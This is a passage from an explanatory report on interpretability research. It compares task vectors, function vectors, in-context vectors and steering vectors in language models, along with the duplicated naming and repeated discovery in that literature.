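# Naming fragmentation and duplicated discovery in interpretability research

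## Background: activation vectors, synonyms and repeated discovery

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks. Researchers who work on language models have repeatedly found similar things inside them and published them under different names. The main case is a family of vectors (lists of numbers). A researcher can read such a vector from a model's internal state while the model processes one text, then insert it while the model processes another to change its behaviour. The family includes task vectors, function vectors, in-context vectors and steering vectors, and *activation vector* is this report's umbrella term for them. Whether the names refer to one thing or several depends partly on experimental results and partly on what "the same" means.

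### Inside a transformer

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The prompt *big → small, hot →*, for example, might become six tokens: *big*, the arrow, *small*, the comma, *hot* and the second arrow. The model turns each token into a vector, typically of several thousand numbers, and passes the six vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result to them. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final arrow into a probability for every possible next token. If it completes the pattern correctly, *cold* is among the most probable.

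A layer has two parts: an attention module, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, leave out a rescaling step and write the computation as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

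where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. Substituting each layer's equation into the next gives

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right).$$

At any depth, the stream equals the original token vectors plus everything the layers have added so far. Because it is a sum, a researcher can identify what a single component contributed, remove it, or add a vector that no component produced.

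The attention module consists of several attention heads that work in parallel and move information between token positions. At the second arrow, a head computes a *query* vector from the residual stream there, and it computes a *key* and a *value* vector at every position up to and including the arrow. It scores each position by taking the dot product of the query and that position's key (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) and dividing it by the square root of the head's dimension. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that sum to one. One head might put nearly all its weight on *hot*, another on *small*. Each head then averages the values using its weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the product to the residual stream at the arrow. Only attention heads carry information across positions, so anything the model uses from *big → small* to complete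 *hot →* has to reach the second arrow through them. This makes the second arrow a natural place to look for a vector that represents the task.

The model has to infer the task, "give the opposite", from the example in the prompt. It does so with no change to its weights, the numbers that training fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning. It works imperfectly in small models. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, gave two open models, GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B, ten worked examples of antonyms and got the right word from each about 65% of the time. Suppose a model completes *hot →* correctly after an example and wrongly without one. The weights are identical in the two runs, so the difference must lie in the activations, the intermediate vectors that the model computes from the text. The obvious experiment is to take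 that difference out of one run and put it into another that contains no examples.

### Adding, replacing and comparing vectors

There are two ways to put a vector back. Suppose a researcher has a vector $v$ from some run on antonym examples, and now runs the model on the bare prompt *fast →*. She can add $v$ to the residual stream at the arrow after layer $\ell$, usually with a multiplier $\alpha$ to set the strength:

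$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v.$$

Or she can replace what is there:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow v.$$

Addition keeps everything the earlier layers computed about *fast* at that position, while replacement discards it. The model can then recover it only if attention heads in later layers copy it again from the token *fast*. Researchers also use replacement to measure how much an activation matters. In activation patching, they replace an activation in one run with its value from another run and measure the change in the output.

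Researchers usually justify expecting a sensible effect from adding a vector by citing the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations. If so, adding a multiple of the direction strengthens the concept, and projecting an activation onto the direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation because steering along single directions often works, but researchers have also found representations that no single direction describes well.

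Comparisons between activation vectors can be hard to interpret when the vectors are applied in different ways. Yanaka and Yamamoto tested two kinds of vector on tasks about negation. They took a task vector from the end of a prompt of examples and used it to replace an activation in another run. They also computed a function vector, the sum of the mean outputs of the few attention heads that most affect performance on such tasks, and added it to the activations. When the task was to pick out the negating word in a sentence, function vectors had a large effect in the middle layers and task vectors in the late ones. Yanaka and Yamamoto offer two explanations. The vectors may contain different information, since one comes from a few heads and the other from the whole residual stream. Or the difference may come from the operations, since adding a vector late cannot undo what earlier layers have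 computed, while replacement overwrites it. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the vector and the operation changed together. The late replacements may also have worked because the residual stream already contained the answer from the run that supplied the vector. The only possible answers are *not*, *no* and *n't*, so copying the answer would often produce the same output as copying the task.

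To compare two vectors directly, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

In two dimensions, $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$ both have length 5 and their dot product is 24, so their cosine similarity is $24/25 = 0.96$, which means they point in nearly the same direction. For $(3,4)$ and $(-4,3)$ it is 0, because they are at right angles. For $(3,4)$ and $(6,8)$ it is exactly 1, because cosine similarity ignores length, even though adding the longer vector to a residual stream shifts it twice as far.

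Intuition from two dimensions makes low cosine similarities in a model's residual stream look closer to chance than they are. Two random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, which is below 0.02 for 4,096 dimensions. A similarity of 0.3 is therefore far beyond chance in a residual stream of that size, even though the corresponding angle of 73 degrees looks nearly perpendicular on paper.

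High cosine similarities can mislead too. The vectors $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$ have a similarity of 0.98, but if every prompt produces the component of 10, subtracting it leaves $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, which point in opposite directions. A low similarity also doesn't prove that two vectors have different effects. Barez and colleagues give the example that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request may not be the only structure in the model that does so.

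### Two names for one thing, one name for two

Synonyms are different names for the same thing, while a homonym is one name for different things. "Task vector", for example, is a homonym because it can mean either a vector read from a model's activations or the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original weights. Many pairs of findings are only related. They overlap in method or effect, but a researcher who treated them as interchangeable would eventually make a wrong prediction.

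These definitions depend on what counts as the same "thing". Two activation vectors might count as the same because the same formula produces them, because they point the same way, because they change the output in the same way, or because the later layers process them by the same mechanism. Vectors can match on one of these criteria and differ on another. Task vectors and function vectors have different formulas, but Yanaka and Yamamoto call both "function vectors" and later report that the two behave differently. Using one name is a reasonable convenience in a short paper, but it also shows how easily an attempt to remove synonyms can create a homonym.

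Psychologists have worried about this for over a century, because they use questionnaires to measure things they can't see, such as traits and attitudes, and anyone can name a questionnaire. *Beyond redundancy*, a 2026 paper on the multiplication of psychological constructs, traces the vocabulary to two early sources. Edward Thorndike described the jingle fallacy in 1904, the assumption that two measures assess the same thing because they have the same name. Truman Kelley added the jangle fallacy in 1927, the assumption that two measures assess different things because their names differ. Both fallacies are inferences from names, so a synonym does no harm to a reader who knows it is one.

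Both mistakes are easy to find. For the jingle fallacy, *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes* (2023) counts 19 different tests in one database under the name "theory of planned behavior questionnaire" and 15 under "job satisfaction scale". *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* illustrates the jangle fallacy with "grit" and "conscientiousness", two labels that can be given to much the same questionnaire items. The psychologist Jack Block complained in 1995 that the two fallacies "waste scientific time" and hide correspondences that cumulative knowledge could build on, as quoted in Improbable Research's *Science fallacies in the Jingle Jangle Jungle* (2020).

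According to *Beyond redundancy*, psychologists have concentrated on jangle fallacies, because standard statistical tools can detect redundant measures, and have neglected cases where the same word refers to different things. Interpretability researchers could develop the same imbalance, because cosine similarity is easy to compute and a high value is a tempting reason to merge two names.

One of psychology's remedies is software that compares the wording of questionnaires with the wording of their labels. It flags a jingle fallacy when similar labels cover dissimilar content, and a jangle fallacy when dissimilar labels cover similar content. *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, which describes one such system, notes that someone must still choose the similarity threshold, and that the number of fallacies found depends on that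 choice.

### Multiple discovery

Synonyms often begin when two groups find the same thing without knowing of each other. Such independent discoveries are common. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148. It names Bell and Gray for the telephone (both 1876), Daguerre and Niépce as well as Talbot for photography (1839), and five people for the conservation of energy, four of them dated 1847. AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a short summary of their paper, reports their conclusion that an invention is inevitable once the preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor.

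Robert Merton, the American sociologist of science, went further in 1961. He called independent repeat discoveries "multiples" and one-off discoveries "singletons", and he held that multiples are the normal pattern and that singletons need explaining. The blog series *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his boldest version, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". In the historian John Hedley Brooke's account, one of Merton's better arguments was that scientists worry so much about priority because they know somebody else is close, and that a singleton is often a discovery others would also have made if the winner had not announced it first.

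The thesis depends heavily on the words "in principle". If every lone discovery counts as a forestalled multiple, no number of lone discoveries could be evidence against it. The weaker claim, that repeat discovery is common, is much better supported, although the 1922 list has some questionable entries. For example, it counts the flying machine as one invention by Wright, Langley "and others", which is a loose definition of a single invention. Counting multiples requires deciding whether two people found the same thing, which is the same judgment needed to identify synonyms.

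If repeated discovery is normal, its occurrence in a young field doesn't show that something has gone wrong. How quickly researchers notice the repetition is more informative, and the delay varies widely. Darwin received Wallace's account of natural selection in June 1858, and Darwin's friends presented the two men's work together on 1 July. Mendel published his results on heredity in the 1860s, but De Vries, Correns and Tschermak rediscovered them only in 1900.

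Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, explains that publishing a discovery does not ensure that other researchers learn of it. It can get lost in a large literature until someone reports it again. Merton's own subject was an example. Observers from Macaulay to Einstein had remarked on multiple independent discoveries, but for at least a century and a half, each rediscovery of the idea did little to develop it.

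Different names lengthen the delay, since a researcher who searches for one name will not find papers that use the other. Citations can reveal duplication even when the names differ. Garfield (2004), in *The Unintended and Unanticipated Consequences of Robert K. Merton*, recalls that one stated goal of his Science Citation Index was to prevent or identify unwitting duplication, and that he often found examples by bibliographic coupling, which links two papers because they cite the same earlier work. The method only works when papers share references, which interpretability papers did not always do. Barez and colleagues describe early work on language and on vision as separate lines of research that asked related questions, sometimes with similar techniques.

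Researchers' ignorance of each other's papers only partly explains why activation vectors have several names. In October 2023, one group introduced task vectors and another introduced function vectors, and later papers routinely cite the two as concurrent work. Yet both names are still used, along with in-context vectors and the older steering vectors. Researchers extract all four kinds of vector from a model's activations and put them back in to change what the model does, and the behavioral effects appear similar.

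## Vectors taken from worked examples: task, function and in-context vectors

Task vectors, function vectors and in-context vectors all come from examples of a task, but researchers extract them from different places in the model and insert them in different ways. To compare the methods, let $[S,x]$ be a prompt with a set of examples $S$ followed by a query $x$, and let $[x]$ be the query alone. Let $h_\ell(p)$ be the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at the last token of a prompt $p$.

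### Task vectors

When a model completes *Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →* with *Yellow*, its later layers might keep drawing on the individual examples until the end. Or its early layers might compress the examples into a summary of the rule, which the later layers then apply to *Corn*. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, argued for the summary and wrote it as

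$$T([S,x]) = f(x;\,\mathcal{A}(S)).$$

Here $T$ is the whole model, $\mathcal{A}$ is the part that turns the examples into a vector $\theta$, and $f$ is the part that applies $\theta$ to the query.

An ordinary run can't show whether this is right. By the middle layers, the state at the last arrow may already contain information about *Corn*, and the later layers can still attend to the examples. So Hendel and colleagues split the computation into two runs. In the first, they gave the model the examples with a dummy query $x'$, such as *Plum*, and read the state at the last arrow after layer $L$. In the second, they ran the model on *Corn →* alone and replaced the arrow's state at the same layer:

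$$\theta = h_L([S,x']), \qquad h_L([x]) \leftarrow \theta.$$

The second run contains no examples, so any information about the task, naming a colour, has to come from $\theta$. The name "task vector" comes from earlier work on model weights. The method doesn't fix the layer $L$, so it was chosen by testing every layer on a separate set of queries. Accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in models of different sizes.

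They tried this on 18 tasks with one-token answers, in four groups: algorithmic tasks such as giving the next letter, translation, grammar, and factual knowledge such as capital cities. They used seven open models: LLaMA with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, GPT-J, and three Pythia models with 2.8 to 12 billion. With the vector in place of the examples, the models kept on average about 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with the examples in the prompt. With neither examples nor a vector, they reached only 10 to 20%.

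Results on individual tasks vary widely around the averages. GPT-J put letters into lowercase 100% of the time with examples and 46% with the task vector. On the next-letter task, though, the vector did better than the examples (100% against 86%). The smallest Pythia model fell from 76% to 26% on English-to-Spanish translation when the vector replaced the examples. Some tasks hardly need a vector, since the largest LLaMA model picked the first item of a list 96% of the time with no examples.

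A second experiment put a task vector in conflict with the prompt. Hendel and colleagues left examples of one task in place and replaced the last arrow's state with the vector for another. With past-tense examples in the prompt and a vector for the *-ing* form, the model produced the *-ing* form 95% of the time. An uppercase vector overrode next-letter examples 77% of the time, and a first-item vector overrode last-item examples 78% of the time. The later layers still had access to the examples but mostly used the vector instead. This is good evidence for the two-stage picture, though it comes from only three pairs of simple tasks.

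To test whether $\theta$ represents the task or the particular words in the examples, Hendel and colleagues computed 50 vectors per task in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, varying the examples and the dummy query each time. Vectors for the same task lay closer together than vectors for different tasks. They also converted the vectors into word probabilities, as the model does with its last layer's output. The French-to-English vector from the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA gave "English" and "translate" among its top 20 tokens, although neither word had appeared in the prompt. I would not give this much weight, because the same vector from the largest Pythia model gave mostly single letters and words like "in" and "and".

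### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, started from nearly the same observation. They averaged the last-token state over many prompts $P_t$ for a task $t$,

$$\bar h^t_\ell = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} h_\ell(p),$$

and added the average to the residual stream of a prompt without examples. Doing this at layer 12 of GPT-J's 28 layers made the model produce antonyms with 24.3% accuracy. They then asked which attention heads had put the task into that state.

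Let $a_{\ell j}(p)$ be what head $j$ in layer $\ell$ adds to the residual stream at the last token. For each head, Todd and colleagues first computed the mean output $\bar a^t_{\ell j}$ over 100 prompts, each with ten examples. Next they made prompts $\tilde p$ in which they had shuffled the answers, so that *hot* might be paired with *tall* and *big* with *cold*, and no rule connected the two sides. Then they ran the model on a shuffled prompt, swapped in one head's mean output from the good prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rose:

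$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^t_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y].$$

Here $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability the model gives to $y$, and CIE stands for causal indirect effect. If the model gives *cold* a probability of 0.05 on the shuffled prompt and 0.12 after the swap, the head's effect is 0.07. The procedure is activation patching applied to one head at a time.

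They averaged the effect over 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks and kept the highest-scoring heads as a set $\mathcal{H}$. In GPT-J, that meant 10 of 448 heads; in the largest model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, it meant 100. The function vector is the sum of their mean outputs, and it goes into the last token's state about a third of the way up the model, which is layer 9 in GPT-J:

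$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell,j)\in\mathcal{H}} \bar a^t_{\ell j}, \qquad h_9([x]) \leftarrow h_9([x]) + v_t.$$

The set of heads is the same for every task, and only their mean outputs differ. These heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples (*cold*, *small*), as one would expect if they carry information about the task.

On six tasks, with no examples in the prompt, GPT-J answered 5.5% of queries correctly by itself, 9.5% with the plain average $\bar h^t_9$ added, and 57.5% with the function vector. The function vector raised Llama 2 70B's accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. Todd and colleagues counted only queries that the model could answer when given ten examples, so these figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers, though results were similar without this filter. GPT-J's accuracy with the function vector also varied widely by task; it was 83% on capital cities but only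 20% on the past tense.

The function vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After a prompt of the form *The word "x" means*, GPT-J produced the antonym within five tokens 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55% of the time with it.

A function vector seems to work partly by making a class of words more likely, such as the names of capitals, but how much of its effect this explains depends on the task. Todd and colleagues tested this by constructing other vectors that gave almost exactly the same word probabilities when decoded directly. Adding these to GPT-J gave 29% accuracy on capital cities, against 83% for the original function vector. On antonyms the gap was much smaller, 40% against 48%.

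They also took the vector for giving the capital of the first country in a list, subtracted the one for copying the first item, and added the one for copying the last. The result should give the capital of the last country, and it did so 60% of the time, compared with 15% for the function vector they had extracted directly for the task and 32% for ten examples in the prompt. The same construction for the antonym of the last word reached only 7%.

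### Why 9.5% is not the score of a task vector

Although the plain average $\bar h^t_\ell$ looks a lot like Hendel's $\theta$, the two experiments differ in too many ways to treat the increase from 9.5% to 57.5% as the margin by which function vectors outperform task vectors.

Todd and colleagues added the average state to the residual stream, whereas Hendel and colleagues replaced the existing state. Adding one complete residual stream state to another double-counts whatever they share. A function vector leaves out the MLP outputs, the original token vector and most of the heads' outputs, so adding it probably does less damage.

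The layer matters too. The 9.5% was measured at layer 9, which suits function vectors, but the plain average had worked better on antonyms at layer 12. Hendel and colleagues picked the best layer for each model. A function vector can also contain outputs of heads above layer 9, which are absent from any state at layer 9.

Even the baseline accuracies differ widely. In Hendel's experiments, GPT-J got 43% of antonyms right without examples or a vector, and 68% with the task vector. Todd's prompts used a question-and-answer template and a different word list, and GPT-J's unaided average over the six tasks was 5.5%.

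### In-context vectors

Sheng Liu and colleagues introduced in-context vectors in November 2023, within weeks of the other two. Their recipe starts from pairs of texts, one without the desired property and one with it. To make a model less toxic, for example, each pair consists of an insulting sentence $x_i$ and a polite rewrite $y_i$. The researcher runs the model on both and subtracts one set of activations from the other at every layer:

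$$d_{i,\ell} = h_\ell(y_i) - h_\ell(x_i).$$

The in-context vector for layer $\ell$ is the first principal component of these differences, as Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, describe it. That is the single direction that accounts for as much as possible of the variation among them. Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, followed the original procedure for putting it back, which adds the vector at every layer and every token position:

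$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell \quad \text{for all } \ell.$$

The multiplier $\alpha$ needs tuning for each task, because a large value makes the output repetitive or incoherent.

The information about the task comes from the contrast within each pair, so no prompt has to contain several examples of a rule for the model to infer. Despite the name "in-context vectors", the procedure therefore does not require in-context learning. In that respect, in-context vectors are closer to steering vectors than to task vectors or function vectors.

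It is easy to choose the wrong contrast between the texts in a pair. Brumley and colleagues first computed a vector for capitalising words from simple pairs, following Liu's format, and got 26% accuracy, slightly worse than the 29% they got with no vector. They then rewrote the pairs as questions with answers, and accuracy rose to 66.5%. The two texts in each pair had the same word as the question, but one had a random string as the answer and the other had the capitalised word. When they used the question format for detoxification and for turning negative reviews positive, it tended to severely degrade the model's language, so they went back to plain pairs for those tasks. The term "in-context vector" therefore covers vectors computed from quite different contrasts, even within one paper.

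### An earlier finding, and who cited whom

In May 2023, five months before the papers on task vectors and function vectors, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) also made a model perform a task by moving a vector from one prompt to another, in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. They asked the 24-layer GPT2-Medium for the capital of Poland after one worked example, and decoded the residual stream at each layer to see which word the model would have produced had it stopped there. The top word was *Poland* up to layer 18, and became *Warsaw* when the MLP in layer 19 added its output.

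Merullo and colleagues tried that MLP output in a text unrelated to geography, *table mug free China* repeated until the model was about to produce *China* again. When they replaced the MLP outputs in layers 18 to 23 with the vector, the model produced *Beijing*. Over the whole test set, the right answer became the top word 21% of the time for capitals, 54% for capitalising words and 8% for past tenses. Those rates are low, although the average rank of the right capital rose from about tenth to third. In further tests, they found the mechanism only in one-to-one relations, such as country and capital.

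| | Prompts | Activation | Combination | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector | Examples and a dummy query | Residual stream at the last arrow, one middle layer | None | Replaces the same state in a bare prompt |
| Function vector | Ten-example prompts; shuffled ones to choose the heads | Outputs of selected heads at the last token | Mean for each head, then a sum | Added at the last token, a third of the way up |
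| In-context vector | Contrasting pairs of texts | Residual stream at every layer | First principal component of the differences | Added at every layer and position |
| Merullo and colleagues' vector | One worked example | Output of one MLP | None | Replaces the MLP outputs in several late layers |

Hendel and colleagues cite Merullo's paper as concurrent work on a similar phenomenon, call the two sets of findings complementary, and leave the relationship to future research. Unsurprisingly, they do not mention function vectors, since their preprint and *Function Vectors* appeared almost simultaneously, with *Function Vectors* numbered slightly earlier on the preprint server. Todd and colleagues write, referring to Hendel's work, that "a cousin to function vectors has been independently observed", and they equate Hendel's vector with their own plain average. The version containing that remark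 also cites papers from December 2023, so they may have added it after the first posting.

"Cousin" seems a fair description. Todd and colleagues recognised the overlap and said exactly which part of their paper it concerned, which is about as much as one can expect when two groups publish in the same month.

They put more effort into distinguishing function vectors from Merullo's finding. An appendix considers whether a function vector might be a simple offset between word vectors, and offers antonyms as a counterexample. If adding a fixed vector $v$ turned *big* into *small* and also turned *small* into *big*, then $2v = 0$, so $v$ would be zero. This proves that no single offset can work in both directions. The counterexample also requires the antonym vector to work in both directions, which its 48% accuracy does not quite prove, because that accuracy could in principle come from one direction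 only.

Their evidence from layers is stronger. Merullo's vectors are most effective in late layers, while function vectors work in early and middle layers and have almost no effect in late ones. Todd and colleagues infer that a function vector triggers a computation in the layers above it, whereas an offset like Merullo's changes the answer directly. Even if that inference is wrong, a researcher who treated the two as interchangeable would insert one of them at the wrong depth and see little or no effect. By that test, the two names refer to related but different findings.

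Later researchers have been less careful. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, list five other papers, including those of Todd, Liu and Merullo, that found "a single vector that encodes the task information, albeit using different terminology." Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, say in a footnote that task vectors are also called function vectors and that they will use "task vectors" for consistency. But they give that name a new meaning, using it for an average of the states at the arrows, which they add to the model's activations. This is Todd's plain average, the baseline that function vectors were supposed to improve on, and it also differs from Hendel's recipe.

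### How a task vector forms

Hendel and colleagues did not explain how the model builds a task vector or what the later layers do with it. Three groups studied these questions in 2025, with quite different approaches.

Kharlapenko and colleagues tried to split task vectors from Gemma-1 2B, a small Google model, into simpler parts. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. When they applied it directly to a task vector, it returned more than ten features, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the reconstructed vector worked less well than the original. They then adjusted the feature weights by gradient descent to favour combinations that made the model perform the task, with a penalty on large weights. Across several models, this method removed 50 to 80% of the features while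 keeping the vector's effect.

Some of the remaining features are active just before a model carries out a task. The antonym feature, for instance, is active on *and* in the phrase *hot and cold*. In prompts made up of examples, about 90% of these features' total activation was on the arrows. Kharlapenko and colleagues traced these executing features back to others, active earlier in the prompt, that detect that a task has just been performed. Disabling the detecting features also disabled the executing features. On this account, the model recognises the task in the examples, and attention heads and MLPs pass the result to the arrow.

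The cleaning step is the weak point, because its objective rewards the effect on the task and has no term for staying close to the original vector. It can therefore find features that produce antonyms well even if the task vector contained little of them. The disabling experiment is better evidence because it intervenes on what the model itself computes.

Yang and colleagues asked whether task vectors appear in models much simpler than a commercial language model. They trained three-layer transformers from scratch on prompts of number pairs, each prompt following its own linear rule, and then copied a state from a run with examples into a run without them. The error was about 0.25, against 1.2 for random guessing, so the state contained information about the rule. But it was usually noisy, and in deeper models the information appeared to spread over several layers. Prompt format mattered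 even more. The effect appeared when each prompt began with a special token, and it was absent when they put an extra token between input and output, where Hendel's prompts have an arrow. They suspect that a large model uses the arrow because it has learned from ordinary text what an arrow means. If so, certain prompts and training data encourage a compact task vector, but a given model may not have one. To produce a strong one in a chosen place, Yang and colleagues had to add a term to the training objective.

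Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, offer the most definite theory: a task vector acts as a single example, blended from all the examples in the prompt. They derived it for a simplified transformer whose attention has no softmax. Suppose the examples are pairs of vectors $(x_i, y_i)$. Under certain restrictions on the weights, the first layer can minimise the model's error by storing at each arrow a weighted sum of the inputs and the same weighted sum of the outputs:

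$$x_{\mathrm{tv}} = \sum_i \beta_i x_i, \qquad y_{\mathrm{tv}} = \sum_i \beta_i y_i.$$

When this pair is moved into a prompt without examples, it acts as the only example there. In the simplified model, a task vector did give the same accuracy as one ordinary example. Measurements in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model also fit the theory's predictions. In the layer just before the best one for inserting a task vector, the last arrow drew on all the example answers. Changing a late example altered the vector more than changing an early one.

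In larger models, though, one blended example can work much better than one real one. In Dong and colleagues' tests on LLaMA with 13 billion parameters, a task vector gave 85% on grammatical tasks, while a single example in the prompt gave 56%. This doesn't refute the theory, because a blend of ten examples may be less ambiguous than any one of them, but it makes the comparison with a single example less exact. In the proof, the vector also forms at the arrow, where Yang and colleagues found nothing in their small models. The architectures differ (Yang's kept the softmax and had no position codes), so the proof can't establish what happens at the arrow in a real language model.

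### Where a single vector fails

Dong and colleagues' theory led them to a new prediction. If a task vector is one blended example, a simplified model that has only this example predicts the output for a new input $x$ as

$$\hat y = y_{\mathrm{tv}}\,(x_{\mathrm{tv}} \cdot x),$$

which multiplies $x$ by a matrix of rank one. They proved that such a matrix can map $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$ only if $y = x$ or $y = -x$. So task vectors should fail on two-way tasks, such as swapping the case of a letter, where the prompt mixes $a \to A$ with $B \to b$.

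Task vectors did fail, except on copying and antonyms. With ten examples in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA swapped case perfectly. Task vectors scored 91% on lowercase to uppercase and 99% on the reverse, but only 55% when the task mixed both directions, where the model chose the right letter but more or less guessed its case. Copying corresponds to $y = x$, and Dong and colleagues match antonyms, on which task vectors scored 73%, to $y = -x$. The antonym score also supports Todd's argument about offsets, since a vector that worked in only one direction would struggle to score above 50%.

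The case-swapping result is striking, but I doubt that the mathematics explains it. Every prediction in the formula is a multiple of the same vector $y_{\mathrm{tv}}$. Taken literally, the formula could not map $a$ to $A$ and $b$ to $B$ either, yet task vectors do that well. The later layers of a language model must supply the knowledge of the alphabet, while the vector only selects what to do with it. A simpler explanation would be that blending examples of opposite changes cancels the information about which change to make. The results on the other two-way tasks are also less clear. On mixed English and French translation, the model scored only 54% even with the examples in the prompt, against 35% with the vector.

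Dong and colleagues tested whether several task vectors work better than one by putting a different vector at every arrow of a prompt that also contained examples. On two-way tasks with four examples, using five vectors instead of one raised accuracy only from 70.4% to 72.5%. On translation, the extra vectors sometimes made results slightly worse.

Saglam and colleagues found another failure, on numerical tasks. They used small transformers trained to infer functions from pairs of numbers, and gave them prompts longer than any in training. The models stop inferring the function reliably at these lengths, and the researchers reasoned that a good task representation should restore this ability. Function vectors helped somewhat with linear functions, and in-context vectors made the predictions worse. The test is harsh because the models had never learned to handle positions beyond the training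 length, and a vector might represent the function correctly without fixing that.

Their remedy keeps the attention heads but drops the assumption that ten or twenty of them matter equally. It gives every head its own weight $\omega_{\ell j}$ and computes a separate vector for each layer:

$$v^t_\ell = \sum_j \omega_{\ell j}\, \bar a^t_{\ell j}.$$

Gradient descent sets the weights by minimising the model's error on the task. The resulting vector had the highest accuracy in 29 of 30 comparisons on language tasks. It also did well on the numerical tasks after training on prompts only somewhat longer than those the models had been trained on. Saglam and colleagues argue that it succeeds by representing the task rather than by retraining the model, since it adjusts only 96 numbers in the small transformers, and a standard fine-tuning method that adjusted 196,000 brought no notable improvement.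 Still, a vector optimised to produce the right answers is weaker evidence about what the model does unaided than one that a researcher extracts directly from its activations. Saglam and colleagues call theirs a "learnable task vector", although its formula derives from Todd's function vector, not Hendel's task vector.

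## Vectors taken from contrasting prompts: the steering methods

To compute a steering vector, researchers usually run a model on texts that show some behaviour and on texts that don't, then subtract one set of activations from the other. In-context vectors come from the same kind of contrast. The steering methods differ mainly in how they turn many differences into one vector. This choice matters because two versions of the same method can produce vectors at right angles to each other.

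### From word offsets to optimised vectors

The idea is older than today's language models. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published a small network that learned one fixed vector for each word by predicting words from their neighbours. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives the standard illustration of what such vectors can do:

$$v_{\text{king}} - v_{\text{man}} + v_{\text{woman}} \approx v_{\text{queen}}.$$

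The offset $v_{\text{woman}} - v_{\text{man}}$ comes from one pair of words. Adding it to a third word changes that word's gender, but it can change other things too. In Braun's example of a bad case, *doctor* − *man* + *woman* lands near *nurse*.

In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors, which they computed by a different method. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish a network's activations on images of a concept, such as stripes, from its activations on other images. The classifier's weights gave them a direction for the concept, which they used to measure how much the concept affected the network's predictions.

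The term "steering vector" goes back to a 2022 paper by Subramani and colleagues, who found their vectors by optimisation. They started from a random vector and used gradient descent to adjust it until GPT-2, with its weights frozen, produced a chosen sentence $s$:

$$v = \arg\max_{v}\, \log P(s \mid h + v).$$

This worked almost perfectly, but every new vector needed its own search, and a vector found this way may not resemble anything the model computes on its own. In *EasySteer*, a software library for steering, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) call methods that search for a vector "learning-based" and methods that calculate one directly from activations "analysis-based". The best-known steering methods are analysis-based.

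### One difference, or the mean of many

The simplest steering vector is a single difference. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, run the model on two short prompts, $p_+$ and $p_-$, such as *Love* and *Hate*, and subtract:

$$v = h_\ell(p_+) - h_\ell(p_-).$$

The researchers call their method activation addition, and cite as precedents arithmetic on word vectors and a direction in image generators that adds a smile to a face. They pad the shorter prompt so that every token has a counterpart, then multiply the differences between the two prompts' activations by a coefficient and add them at a chosen position in a new prompt. Given *I hate you because*, the model normally continued with an insult. With the *Love* − *Hate* vector, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Another vector, made from *weddings*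 and a blank prompt, was added at different layers. At the best layer, GPT-2-XL used wedding-related words in over 90% of completions, compared with about 2% without the vector.

Two prompts always differ in several ways, and a single subtraction keeps all of them. *Love* and *Hate* differ in sentiment, but also in spelling and in the words that tend to follow them. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduce this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Each pair repeats the same two-option question. One copy ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, the other with the other letter. They read the activations $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ at those letters and compute

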